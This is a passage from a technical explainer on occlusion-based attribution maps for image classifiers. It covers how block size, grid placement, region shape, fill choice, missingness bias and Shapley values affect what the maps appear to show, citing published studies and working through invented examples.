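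They compared the map from a 29-pixel square with the maps from squares of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. In a second test they compared a 53-pixel square with squares of 52 and 54 pixels. One of their measures of agreement was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. They also recorded how much the localisation error, a measure of how badly the map locates the main object, varied with square size for each photograph.

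| Classifier | Similarity, 5 to 53 pixels | Similarity, one-pixel change | Localisation error, 5 to 53 pixels (mean ± spread) | Localisation error, one-pixel change (mean ± spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.33 ± 0.17 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.35 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |

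A one-pixel change left the maps looking nearly the same but changed the localisation errors considerably. The paper's text gives the spread as about 10% of the mean for the two standard networks, but its table of exact values implies about a quarter (0.09 on a mean of 0.35 and 0.12 on a mean of 0.46). The errors probably vary this much because localisation tests cut the map off at a threshold and draw a box around what remains, so a small change near the threshold can add or remove a whole region. The deletion test, which hides regions in order of claimed importance, was steadier, with a one-pixel spread of 7% to 8% of the mean for the standard networks.

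Block size affects the map for a single photograph much more than the averages show. GoogLeNet's mean localisation error was 0.34 over the wide range of sizes and 0.35 over the narrow one, yet for a single photograph the error typically varied by 0.22 over the wide range. Two block sizes may therefore seem equally good on average over a data set but give quite different maps for the one picture a user needs to explain.

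ResNet-50's high similarity of 0.82 may not mean that its maps are stable. Two nearly blank maps are also very similar, and Bansal and colleagues didn't rescale the sliding-square maps before comparing them. In the same study, robust training made gradient-based maps much more stable but gave no consistent benefit for sliding-square maps. The researchers suggest this is because robust training protects a network against changes to scattered pixels but not against the loss of whole patches.

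Part of the effect of block size probably came from how they drew the maps. By their formula, a 53-pixel square at stride 3 has 58 positions along each side, with centres from about pixel 26 to pixel 197. They then enlarged the 58 by 58 map to the full 224 pixels. This pushes everything outwards from the centre by a factor of about 1.3, so a feature 50 pixels from the centre appears at about 65. With a 5-pixel square the factor is close to 1. An analyst can avoid the distortion by placing each value at the true centre of its window.

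### Sizes chosen for their looks

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show one photograph with maps made using grey squares of several sizes. The maps concentrate on the main subject only when the squares are large. The researchers attribute this difference to the network's nonlinearity, which agrees with the merging formula. The concentration on the subject isn't a reason to prefer large squares, because the maps can't establish that the classifier relied on the subject, which is what the analyst wants to know.

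In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compared squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a picture of a cat and a dog, for the class "tiger cat". They preferred 35 pixels as a good compromise between "sharp results and a smooth appearance". They padded the picture with zeros to get a full-size map, which avoids the stretching described above.

Their preference affects more than how a figure looks, because they also used occlusion maps to judge other methods. Grad-CAM, their own method, computes a map from the gradients in a network's last convolutional layer. To test whether it was faithful to the classifier, they correlated its maps with occlusion maps over 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for three rival methods. They report a single correlation for each method, not broken down by square size. Since the maps of Bansal and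 colleagues changed so much with square size, a different size might well have produced different correlations, and perhaps a different ranking.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, used blocks of 8 pixels because these gave "easily understandable" maps. They add that the most attractive size differs from picture to picture and suggest trying several, depending on the size of the object. They also give a theoretical reason for hiding blocks instead of single pixels. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that nearly everything about a missing one can be inferred from its surroundings. Hiding one pixel therefore removes almost no information if the fill is sampled to fit the surroundings, as in their method and, with a much cruder model of images, in the older prediction difference analysis. This rules out very small blocks but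 gives no reason to prefer 8 to 6 or 12.

These sizes are easier to compare as fractions of the image's width. The 35-pixel square that Selvaraju and colleagues preferred, on the usual 224-pixel input, covers the same fraction as 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image, which is the window size in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*. The 8-pixel block of Yi and colleagues would be about 1 pixel on a CIFAR-10 image. An 8-pixel block on a CIFAR-10 image would be 56 pixels on the larger input, slightly more than the largest square that Bansal and colleagues tried.

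A smooth, compact map centred on the object is easy to read, but that is not evidence that it is correct. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a correct map should be spread out across the water. An analyst who adjusts the block size until the map highlights the ship will have removed the evidence that the classifier relies on the water.

### Where the grid lines fall

Two maps with the same block size can also disagree. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture contains one object of 8 by 8 pixels, and the analyst uses 8-pixel blocks. If the object fills one block, hiding that block removes all of it. If the object is 4 pixels further right and 4 further down, it straddles four blocks, each of which covers a quarter of it. Assume the score is 1 when the object is fully visible and 0 without it, and the classifier recognises the object equally well in both places.

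| How the score depends on the object | Object inside one block | Object split among four blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to the hidden area | 1 in one block | 0.25 in each of four |
| Stays at 1 while at least half is visible | 1 in one block | 0 in each of four |
| Drops to 0 if any quarter is missing | 1 in one block | 1 in each of four |

When the object lies inside one block, all three classifiers have the same map. When it is split between blocks, the maps differ for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. The first classifier's map has a faint patch, the second's is blank, and the third's has a solid square of 16 by 16 pixels, four times the object's area.

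Shifting the grid by half a block reduces the problem. With 8-pixel blocks, the analyst can use the original grid, one moved 4 pixels right, one moved 4 pixels down, and one moved both ways. Counting only full-size blocks, these grids have 16, 12, 12 and 9 blocks, which are the same 49 positions as an 8-pixel square sliding in steps of 4 pixels. In the worst case, no block on the original grid covers more than 25% of an 8-pixel object. With all four grids, some block always covers at least 56% of it. Keeping the four maps separate is better than averaging them, because averaging hides the disagreements that the shifts were meant to reveal.

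Vision transformers complicate the comparison. In a model with 4-pixel patches, an 8-pixel block covers four whole patches, even after a half-block shift of 4 pixels. A 4-pixel block covers exactly one patch on the original grid, but after a half-block shift of 2 pixels it partly covers four. A difference between the two 4-pixel maps may therefore come from the model's patch grid rather than the object.

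### Regions that follow the picture

Square blocks don't follow the outlines of objects. An alternative is to divide the picture into superpixels, irregular regions of adjacent pixels with similar colour. LIME, a widely used attribution method, hides random sets of superpixels and estimates a weight for each one from the resulting scores. A superpixel is less likely than a square to contain part of a wing and part of a cloud, and people find the maps easy to read.

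Using superpixels still involves a choice of size, because someone has to set how many there are. Bansal and colleagues varied that number and, separately, the random seed that determines which superpixels LIME hides. They evaluated the maps with an insertion test, which adds pixels to an empty picture in order of claimed importance and tracks the rise in the classifier's score. The number of superpixels caused 130 times as much variation in the average result as the seed did. Their usual setting was 50 superpixels, which would be about 20 pixels each on a CIFAR-10 image.

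The crisp outlines on such a map also come from the segmentation program. Bansal and colleagues found that changing LIME's random seed left the edges in the maps much the same even where the values changed, and attributed this to the superpixels. A sharply outlined bird on a LIME map therefore doesn't show that the classifier responds to the bird's outline. Hiding a bird-shaped region also leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the classifier may respond to.

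A hierarchical partition avoids having to choose one block size. It merges the most similar neighbouring pixels into regions, then merges those into larger regions until one covers the whole picture, which produces a tree of regions. In *Reasoning with trees*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024) hide each region above a minimum size and record the effect on the classifier's output. They score each region by how far its effect stands out from those of the regions above and below it in the tree, and add these scores from the largest region down to the smallest. They illustrate the addition with a picture of a dog and its owner. If eyes matter to a dog classifier, the map might highlight the owner's eyes as well as the dog's. Adding the score of the surrounding face gives the dog's eyes a higher total than the owner's, because the dog's face also matters to the classifier.

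The method was tested on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with two convolutional networks. For each method, the test measured how often the predicted class changed when the regions that method had marked as important were hidden.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Square occlusion | 13% | 17% |
| LIME | 31% | 29% |
| Tree, regions of at least 64 pixels | 32% | 28% |
| Tree, regions of at least 4 pixels | 44% | 39% |

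Regions that follow the picture did much better than squares on this measure. The advantage shrinks if images whose score fell but whose class stayed the same are also counted. For VGG-16, the totals are then 63% for squares, 69% for LIME, and 58% and 72% for the two trees. The two trees also differ in how they merge regions, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the minimum size alone. Such comparisons are fair only if the methods hide similar areas.

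The tree best shows how the evidence is arranged before its scales are added into one picture, because adding them hides how a region's effect compares with the effects of its parts. If a region has a large effect and its parts have almost none, the parts are redundant. If the parts' effects add up to far more than the whole region's, the classifier needs the parts together. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues caution that segmenting by visible edges builds in human ideas of what belongs together, which makes maps easier to understand but possibly less faithful to the model. They therefore offer a version that merges pixels according to the classifier's gradients.

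### A procedure, and its cost on large images

No block size is correct for all pictures, and the defaults of current libraries still run from 3 pixels to 50. For a CIFAR-10 image, the sensible course is to run several sizes and report how the map changes:

1. Fix the score, the class and the fill before looking at any map.
2. Use blocks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, so that each larger block consists of exactly four smaller ones.
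3. At each size, shift the grid by half a block to the right, down, and both ways. All sizes and shifts together take 1,244 passes.
4. Plot all the maps on one colour scale, in units of the score.
5. For each larger block on the original grid, subtract its value from the sum of its four parts. A clearly negative result suggests redundancy, and a clearly positive one suggests that the parts work together. A result near 0 may mean that the values simply add, or that opposite interactions cancel.
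6. Report the regions that stay above a threshold fixed in advance at every size and shift, and separately those that appear only at some sizes.

A region that appears at only some block sizes is not necessarily an error. The 84-pixel tennis ball was the only thing in the picture, yet it did not show up in the maps made with the three smallest squares.

Very large images require a lot of computation. In a picture of a billion pixels, the scale named in the title of *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, blocks of 8 pixels would need over 15 million passes. Blocks of 256 pixels need about 15,000, but on a scanned tissue slide each could contain dozens of cells. Starting with large blocks and subdividing only those with high values reduces the number of passes, but it can miss redundant evidence. If a large block contains two clusters of abnormal cells, each sufficient for the diagnosis, the block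 will have a high value, but splitting it between the clusters will give two halves with values of 0. If the clusters lie in different large blocks, both blocks may have a value of 0, and neither will be subdivided.

A region that appears at every block size and shift is probably not an artifact of the grid, but its persistence proves little else. The maps are not independent evidence, because each 16-pixel block contains the smaller blocks used in other maps. They also share the same fill, so if the classifier reacts to grey squares against a bright sky, it may do so at every size. An area can also stay blank on every map even though the classifier can use it. In the aeroplane picture, the nose and tail are too far apart for a 16-pixel block to cover both, so if either one were enough for "airplane", both could be blank throughout the series.

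## Choosing what replaces a hidden block

A convolutional network can't skip a hidden block, because its filters need a number at every position. The analyst therefore has to choose a replacement.

The replacement can itself change the classifier's score by creating edges. Suppose a program has rescaled brightness so that the average is 0, a bright sky is 1.2 and a grey fuselage is 0.1. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0 across the plain sky. If a block of sky is filled with 0, the filter gives −1.2 at the block's left border, where the photograph had no edge. The same fill on the fuselage creates an edge of only 0.1. If later layers respond to the strong edge, part of the contribution assigned to the sky block comes from that edge rather than from the loss of the sky.

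In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for changes in a prediction caused by the fill or the shape of the hidden area rather than by the loss of content. If this bias were equal for all blocks, it would add a constant to the map and leave the ranking of the blocks unchanged. It probably varies, though, because the artificial edge depends on how much the fill differs from its surroundings.

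### From black squares to generated scenery

Black is a popular fill because an input of zero seems neutral. Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for this, since networks also add their own constants and the rest of the picture stays visible. Black is also common in photographs, so a black block over a night sky changes almost nothing.

Once normalisation has subtracted the mean, a fill value of zero is the average colour, not black. The ImageNet mean is a mid-grey (red 0.485, green 0.456, blue 0.406 on a scale from 0 to 1). If the program also divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, black becomes about −1.9 in the red channel. The zero image that Agarwal and Nguyen use as a filler is therefore grey, but the "zero-valued" patches in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) are black. A paper that gives its fill as 0 needs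 to state whether that is the value before or after normalisation.

The mean colour can come from the whole data set, the picture or the block itself, and the block's own mean hides the least. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring hidden segments: six fixed colours from white to pink, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own mean. The own-mean fill hid the least information from the classifier, and it hid less as the segments got smaller, because small segments are already nearly uniform. On a CIFAR-10 image, filling 2 by 2 pixel blocks with their own means would change very little.

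The hidden block can be filled with noise, such as a random colour for each pixel. *IBO* (2024), a paper on tissue slides, also describes drawing each pixel from the picture's histogram of intensities. This keeps the overall mix of brightness but can still leave artifacts.

Blurring avoids hard borders but leaves the broad colours in place. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photographs with a radius of 10 pixels, and the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. If a block shows a low contribution under a blurred fill, the blur may therefore have left its evidence intact.

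A compromise that takes little compute is to calculate the fill from the block's surroundings. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) does this with Noisy Linear Imputation, which sets each hidden pixel to a weighted mean of its neighbours. Some neighbours may also be hidden, so the program solves for all the hidden pixels together, with one equation for each. The method needs no trained generator.

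Sampling and inpainting try to fill the block with content that could have been there. Agarwal and Nguyen compared an inpainter, a network that fills holes in pictures, with simpler fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. They covered exactly the bird in each photograph and measured how often a classifier still classified the image correctly.

| Fill over the bird | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
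| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that the inpainter removes a bird's features more effectively than blur or grey. Blur and grey both leave the bird's outline visible, which may explain some of the correct answers. But by the same measure, noise removes the features best, even though it leaves the outline visible too. Low accuracy can mean either that the evidence is gone or that the fill has pushed the classifier towards another class, and the table doesn't show which.

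### Jain and colleagues on blacked-out patches

Jain and colleagues examined that push. They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet validation pictures, each of which has 196 such squares. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the corresponding patches from the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

The ResNet's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes when the images were intact. With half of the squares blacked out at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which a photograph covered in black squares slightly resembles. In one example, the ResNet misclassified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, whichever squares were missing. The transformer classified it as either a flatworm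 or a sea slug.

Hiding the squares that contain the animal can be expected to cause wrong answers, so the researchers also removed the least salient squares first, which usually show background. The ResNet's answers still changed quickly. The researchers measured how closely each new answer was related to the old one in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new answers were largely irrelevant to the picture, while the transformer's were still related to the original class.

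To see how this affects explanations, they ran LIME, which hides random sets of regions, with eight fill colours made by switching red, green and blue fully on or off. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared which patches ranked as most important. On the ResNet, the explanations agreed little better than random ones. LIME's own randomness may account for part of this, since Agarwal and Nguyen found that its maps change with the random seed alone. Strong colours such as pure magenta may also disagree more than the greys and blurs that most analysts use. Even so, an analyst has no principled reason to prefer one of the eight colours.

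The same bias can spoil the deletion test, which hides the supposedly most important regions first. The researchers tested the ResNet with four rankings of regions: one from its own explanation, one from the explanation of a ResNet trained with a different random seed, one from the transformer's explanation, and a random one. All four flipped the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanation caused the most flips, followed by that of a transformer trained with a different seed. The ResNet's explanation and the random ranking caused few.

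They then retrained both networks on pictures with half of the patches removed. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions far longer, and the deletion test could now distinguish its own explanation from a random one. The transformer hardly changed. Much of the ResNet's trouble had therefore come from not being trained on black squares. But retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, because the retrained network may rely on different evidence. It is more useful to a developer who can train on masked pictures from the start and deploy that network.

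Filling the block with the data set's mean colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour per pixel gave results close to those for black, so the bias remained. Blur reduced it but did not eliminate it.

### From half a picture to one block

A block-occlusion map hides only one block at a time, so we should not expect a classifier to label sixteen copies of an aeroplane image, each with one grey block, as mazes. Jain and colleagues mostly report curves over many removed patches, with no separate figure for a single patch. Sridhar and colleagues report that the severity of the bias correlates strongly with the fraction of the input hidden, which suggests that hiding one block causes relatively little bias.

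Jain and colleagues also repeated the tests with squares 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels wide. They found the bias at every size, but it was weaker when the squares were very large. A 56-pixel square covers a sixteenth of their pictures, the same fraction as an 8-pixel block on a CIFAR-10 image. The bias may be weaker partly because large squares have less border for the same hidden area. A 56-pixel square has a border of 224 pixels, while about twelve separate 16-pixel squares are needed to cover the same area, with a combined border of about 784 pixels.

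They also tested CIFAR-10 itself, enlarging the images to 224 by 224 pixels and removing 16-pixel squares, each only about 2.3 pixels wide in the original image. The ResNet again changed its answers much sooner than the transformer did. This shows that the problem isn't limited to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but this test also used many small holes.

The best figures for a single square come from Agarwal and Nguyen, who placed one 53-pixel square, less than 6% of the picture, outside the box around the main object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The class probability changed by an average of 0.09 with a grey fill and 0.04 with an inpainted fill. Only three of the sixteen blocks in the invented aeroplane map have contributions above 0.09, so an effect of this size could easily alter how someone reads the map.

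The gap of 0.05 may not come from missingness bias alone. The grey square may have disturbed the classifier, but it may also have removed background evidence that the inpainter put back.

### Dropping the block from a vision transformer

With a vision transformer, the analyst can remove a block without filling it. The self-attention layers accept any number of patch vectors, often called tokens, so the analyst can delete the block's tokens after the network has added the position vectors. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. A block filled with black pixels still produces tokens, and these can affect the others.

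The blocks have to line up with the patches because Jain and colleagues drop every token that a hidden region touches. If a block is misaligned, this removes slightly more of the image than the block covers. The excess is larger for a CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 224 pixels. An 8-pixel block then measures 56 pixels, or three and a half 16-pixel patches, and touches 16 tokens wherever it lies on the block grid. Dropping those tokens removes 31% more area than the block covers.

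Some of the transformer's advantage in the study came from its architecture, since it still had much less bias than the ResNet when the researchers blacked out pixels for both models. Dropping tokens instead reduced the transformer's bias further.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove each of the 196 tokens in turn and record the change in the probability of the correct class. This produces what amounts to an occlusion map without a fill. Across three transformers with the same architecture but different training methods, removing the most influential token changed that probability by only 0.03 to 0.06 on average, so maps at this resolution consist mostly of very small numbers. Removing the top twenty tokens together changed the probability by 0.08 to 0.21.

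They also compared token removal with adding random noise on 4,375 pictures from 20 classes, using each method to judge whether the prediction depended more on the area outside the object than on the object. The methods disagreed on 20.5% to 40.5% of the pictures, depending on the transformer and on how the researchers summarised the token map. The choice between noise and removal can't explain all of this disagreement, because the researchers added noise to a whole region at once but removed tokens one by one.

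Kang and colleagues argue that a picture with a missing token stays within the model's natural input space. That is a strong claim for a transformer trained only on complete pictures, since the remaining position vectors show where the gap is. Jain and colleagues provide better support, because retraining their transformer with missing tokens barely changed its behaviour. In Sridhar and colleagues' medical tests, however, a simple correction of the output often left less bias than modifying a transformer to ignore hidden patches.

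### Correcting the scores afterwards

That correction, MCal, leaves the classifier untouched and adjusts its logits z:

corrected logits = Wz + b

W is a matrix and b is a list of constants, with 110 numbers between them for a ten-class problem. To fit these numbers, Sridhar and colleagues collect pairs of original and partly hidden pictures, then adjust W and b until the corrected prediction for the partly hidden picture matches the classifier's own prediction for the original. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the picture hidden. In their image tests, they increased this fraction in steps of one sixteenth, the area of one 8-by-8-pixel block in a CIFAR-10 image.

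They measure the bias by how far hiding random regions shifts the frequencies of the predicted classes. If p_k is the share of original pictures that the classifier assigns to class k, and q_k is the share after hiding, then

missingness bias = the sum over all classes of q_k · ln(q_k / p_k)

The bias is 0 if the shares stay the same. If each CIFAR-10 class starts at 10%, and grey squares raise the share of "frog" to 28% and lower the other nine to 8% each, the bias is 0.13.

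The image tests used brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides, with parts covered by black patches. In one brain scan, the transformer changed its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" when the patches covered irrelevant regions, although the tumour was still visible. MCal was often competitive with retraining, which led the researchers to call the bias a superficial feature of the output. They did not test MCal on everyday photographs.

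Analysts should be cautious about using MCal for block maps for two reasons. First, the fitting procedure rewards the corrected classifier for keeping its original answer even when the hidden part contained the evidence, so the correction may shrink genuine contributions as well as false ones. Second, the map describes the classifier together with its correction. Analysts who use MCal should therefore publish the uncorrected map next to the corrected one.

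### Prediction difference analysis

The other approach is to make the fill less strange. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replace a block with many possible contents instead of one. They build on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, which treats a hidden feature as unknown and averages the classifier's prediction over the values it might have had:

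p(class | everything except the block) = the sum over possible contents of p(contents | everything except the block) · p(class | picture with those contents)

The earlier method assumed that a feature is independent of all the others. This is a poor assumption for neighbouring pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues condition on the immediate surroundings instead:

1. Choose a window of 10 by 10 pixels and a patch of 14 by 14 pixels around it, which leaves a rim two pixels wide.
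2. Draw new contents for the window from a statistical model of image patches, given the pixels in the rim. The model is a multivariate normal distribution.
3. Run the classifier on the altered picture and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat this for ten draws and average the ten probabilities.
5. Subtract the log-odds of the average from the log-odds for the original picture. With logarithms to base 2, a difference of 1 means that the odds have halved.
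6. Slide the window across the picture, and give each pixel the average result of all the windows that covered it.

In the invented aeroplane example, the original probability is 0.975, or 5.3 in base-2 log-odds. Suppose four draws for the tail block give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65. Their average is 0.80, or 2.0 in log-odds, so the tail's contribution is 3.3. The grey fill gave a probability of 0.686 and a contribution of 4.2. Taking the log-odds of each draw before averaging would change the tail's contribution from 3.3 to 2.9.

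To test whether conditioning helps, Zintgraf and colleagues also filled the block with the same area from other photographs, which ignores the surroundings. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, conditional sampling gave maps more concentrated around the object. The pasted fills gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

The method was slow, at 20 to 70 minutes per picture depending on the network. Sliding a 10-pixel window over a 224-pixel image one pixel at a time, with ten draws at each position, takes 462,250 passes. Sixteen separate blocks on a CIFAR-10 image, with ten draws each, take 160. The more lasting difficulty, as Sarpong and Commey note, is that the method needs a model of what could plausibly fill the gap. A normal distribution conditioned on a two-pixel rim can continue a colour gradient but is unlikely to produce a convincing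 wing.

### Inpainting

An inpainter can use the whole picture to fill the hidden block. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the grey square with the output of DeepFill-v1, an inpainter trained on the same data set as the classifier, and kept the rest of the sliding-window method unchanged.

Their strongest evidence is about grey fills. In one photograph, greying out the background around an intact freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003. They also examined 100,000 pictures in which LIME had greyed out random regions. The classifier assigned about 20.5% of them to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When the regions were inpainted instead, its answers were spread almost evenly over the classes. The grey-fill results closely match what Jain and colleagues later found for black squares.

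The evidence that inpainting makes better maps is more mixed. Inpainting made the sliding-window maps more consistent across five window sizes on two of three similarity measures. The error in locating the main object fell from 41.9% to 38.95%, but drawing a box around the whole picture had an error of 39.7%. Better localisation is also weak evidence that the maps are accurate. Inpainters continue backgrounds well but recreate hidden objects poorly, so their fills tend to move the map onto the object regardless of what the classifier uses.

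Which part of the picture is missing also matters. When the researchers kept the bird and used the inpainter DeepFill-v1 to fill in the background, a task it had not been trained for, it added feathers and beaks to the scene.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures from text prompts, are much better at inventing content, but this creates new problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to replace the regions that an attribution map marks as important, with a prompt that names the class the classifier ranked second. The test leaves out classes that the generator can't draw reliably. It replaces at most half of the picture, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object, and it works in patches of 16 pixels, because the generator handles isolated single pixels poorly.

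Prompting for the second-ranked class also changes what the contribution means. If a cat's ears are replaced with a dog's ears, the fall in the "cat" score combines the loss of cat evidence with the addition of dog evidence. This replacement is a reasonable way to investigate why the classifier chose cat over dog, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the ears.

### When the fill puts the evidence back

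Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a drawback of realistic fills is that a pixel gets a high value only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its neighbours. A patch of clear sky is easy to predict, so the sampler or inpainter replaces it with more clear sky. The classifier then receives nearly the same picture, and the patch's contribution is close to 0 however much the classifier relies on sky.

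Two made-up classifiers score the aeroplane picture. One recognises aeroplanes by the amount of sky around them, and its score falls by 0.05 for each hidden sky block. The other ignores the sky, but its score falls by 0.05 whenever a grey square creates sharp edges against a bright background.

| Classifier | Contribution of a sky block, grey fill | Contribution of a sky block, inpainted sky |
|---|---|---|
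| Relies on the amount of sky | +0.05 | 0 |
| Ignores sky but reacts to grey edges | +0.05 | 0 |

The grey map is accurate for the classifier that relies on sky, and the inpainted map is accurate for the one that doesn't. Both classifiers produce the same pair of maps, so even someone who has both maps can't tell the classifiers apart.

The best argument for realistic fills is that a classifier learns from intact photographs, so its training doesn't determine how it should respond to a grey square in the sky. Its response to the square may therefore reveal little about how it handles the pictures it is meant for. With a realistic fill, the original is compared with another picture that the classifier could plausibly be given. On this view, a value of 0 for a block of sky is correct, since the rest of the picture already contains whatever information the block provided.

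Supporters of plain fills can reply that the analyst wants to know what the classifier does with the pixels it receives, and that whether a block contains unique information is a separate question about photographs. A grey square definitely removes the sky. It is also the same in every picture, anyone can reproduce it, and it doesn't depend on a second network with its own training and mistakes. An inpainter trained on the same photographs as the classifier may have learned the same associations, such as water around ships, and will tend to restore the cue the analyst is testing.

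Predictable areas don't always drop out of the map. When Zintgraf and colleagues filled hidden blocks with sampled pixels in a picture of a balloon, the map for AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of their three networks, still gave weight to the sky. They suggest that AlexNet relies more on context. That may be right, but their sampler was crude, and the network may have reacted to an unnatural texture in the sampled sky.

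The argument for plain fills is stronger when the suspected cue is a predictable background, such as sky, grass or water. An inpainter will tend to redraw it, so a low value is almost guaranteed and should not count as evidence that the classifier ignores the background. But an inpainter will probably remove a watermark in a corner cleanly, because the surroundings don't predict it. A realistic fill is then the better choice, because it doesn't add a visible square to the image.

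### Comparing fills and reporting disagreement

Each fill has different flaws, so an analyst should use several and keep their maps separate. Using four fills is practical for a CIFAR-10 image with sixteen blocks. Grey, black and blur take 16 passes each, and ten sampled or inpainted versions of every block take 160. With one pass for the original image, the total is 209.

1. Write down each fill in pixel values before normalisation, or name the generator and its settings.
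2. Check what the fill leaves behind. Blur some whole pictures and record the score of the correct class. If it stays well above chance, low contributions under blur mean little.
3. Check what the fill adds. Cover one random block in each of several hundred pictures and count the predicted classes. A surplus of one class suggests that the fill itself attracts the classifier to it.
4. Look at the altered pictures. An inpainter may have drawn a second aeroplane, or restored the one it was supposed to remove.
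5. Make one map per fill, on the same colour scale. For sampled fills, also report how much the score varied between draws.
6. For each block, report the lowest and highest contribution across the fills, and mark the blocks where the sign changes or only some fills exceed a threshold set in advance.

Some disagreements between the maps are informative:

| Grey fill | Inpainted fill | Likely explanations |
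|---|---|---|
| High | High | The block contains evidence that its surroundings don't supply |
| High | Near 0 | The grey square had an effect of its own, or the inpainter restored the evidence |
| Near 0 | High | The block was grey already, or the inpainter added something that lowers the score |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The block is irrelevant, or other blocks carry the same evidence |

If grey gives a high value and inpainting a value near 0, the analyst can test further by pasting in blocks from other photographs. For the aeroplane's sky, some blocks could show sky of a different shade and others grass or brick, all of which leave a visible seam. If the score falls for grass and brick but not for the pasted sky, the classifier is probably responding to what the block shows. If it falls equally for all of them, the seam is the more likely cause. The pasted sky should contrast with its surroundings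 about as strongly as the grass does, because a fainter seam could also explain why the score didn't fall.

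## Hiding blocks one at a time or in combination

If a picture contains more evidence than the label requires, hiding one block may change nothing, whatever the fill. For example, an invented classifier labels a picture "airplane" if at least 6 of its 16 blocks are blue, and uses no other information. One picture shows an aircraft in the four central blocks (B2, B3, C2 and C3) and clear blue sky in the other twelve. Hidden blocks are filled with grey, and the score is 1 if the label is "airplane" and 0 otherwise.

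| Hidden | Blue blocks left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 1 |
| Any one sky block | 11 | 1 |
| All four aircraft blocks | 12 | 1 |
| One quadrant of 16 by 16 pixels | 9 | 1 |
| Two quadrants | 6 | 1 |
| Any seven sky blocks | 5 | 0 |
| All twelve sky blocks | 0 | 0 |

The block-occlusion map is 0 everywhere, although the classifier uses only blue sky to decide the label. Larger blocks don't help. Each quadrant contains three sky blocks and one aircraft block, so hiding a quadrant leaves nine blue blocks, three more than the classifier requires. The label changes only when at least seven sky blocks are hidden. An analyst who tried every group of up to six blocks would run 14,892 altered copies and get a score of 1 each time. Of the 11,440 groups of exactly seven blocks, only the 792 that consist entirely of sky change the label.

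An analyst who already suspects that the classifier relies on the sky needs only two copies of the image, one with the sky hidden and one with the aircraft hidden. Hiding blocks jointly therefore takes far fewer copies to test a particular suspicion than to search for one.

Few real classifiers have such a sharp threshold, and their scores may drop slightly with each hidden block. But the blank maps of the large tennis ball show that something similar happens with real networks.

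### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory, published in 1953, for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. In an image, the blocks are the players. Write v(S) for the score when only the blocks in group S are visible and the fill covers the rest. With n blocks, the Shapley value of block i is

φ(i) = the sum, over all groups S that do not contain i, of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

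where |S| is the number of blocks in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when block i joins the group. The first is a weight, and it comes from a simple procedure. Start with a picture covered entirely by the fill, uncover the blocks one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score rises when block i appears. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

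In the blue-block picture, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the sixth sky block is uncovered. Each of the twelve sky blocks is equally likely to be the sixth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/12. Uncovering an aircraft block never changes the score, so all four aircraft blocks have a value of 0. The sixteen values add up to 1, which is the original picture's score minus the all-grey picture's score. Shapley values add up to this difference for every classifier, whereas single-block contributions can add up to almost anything.

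The Shapley map correctly highlights the sky, but it would look the same if the classifier needed only one blue block, or all twelve. The jump would come at the first sky block added in the former case and at the twelfth in the latter, but each sky block would still have a 1/12 chance of causing it.

The earlier example of a cat's two ears, covered by blocks A and B, shows why this happens.

| Case | Contribution of A when hidden alone | Rise in score when A is shown alone | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
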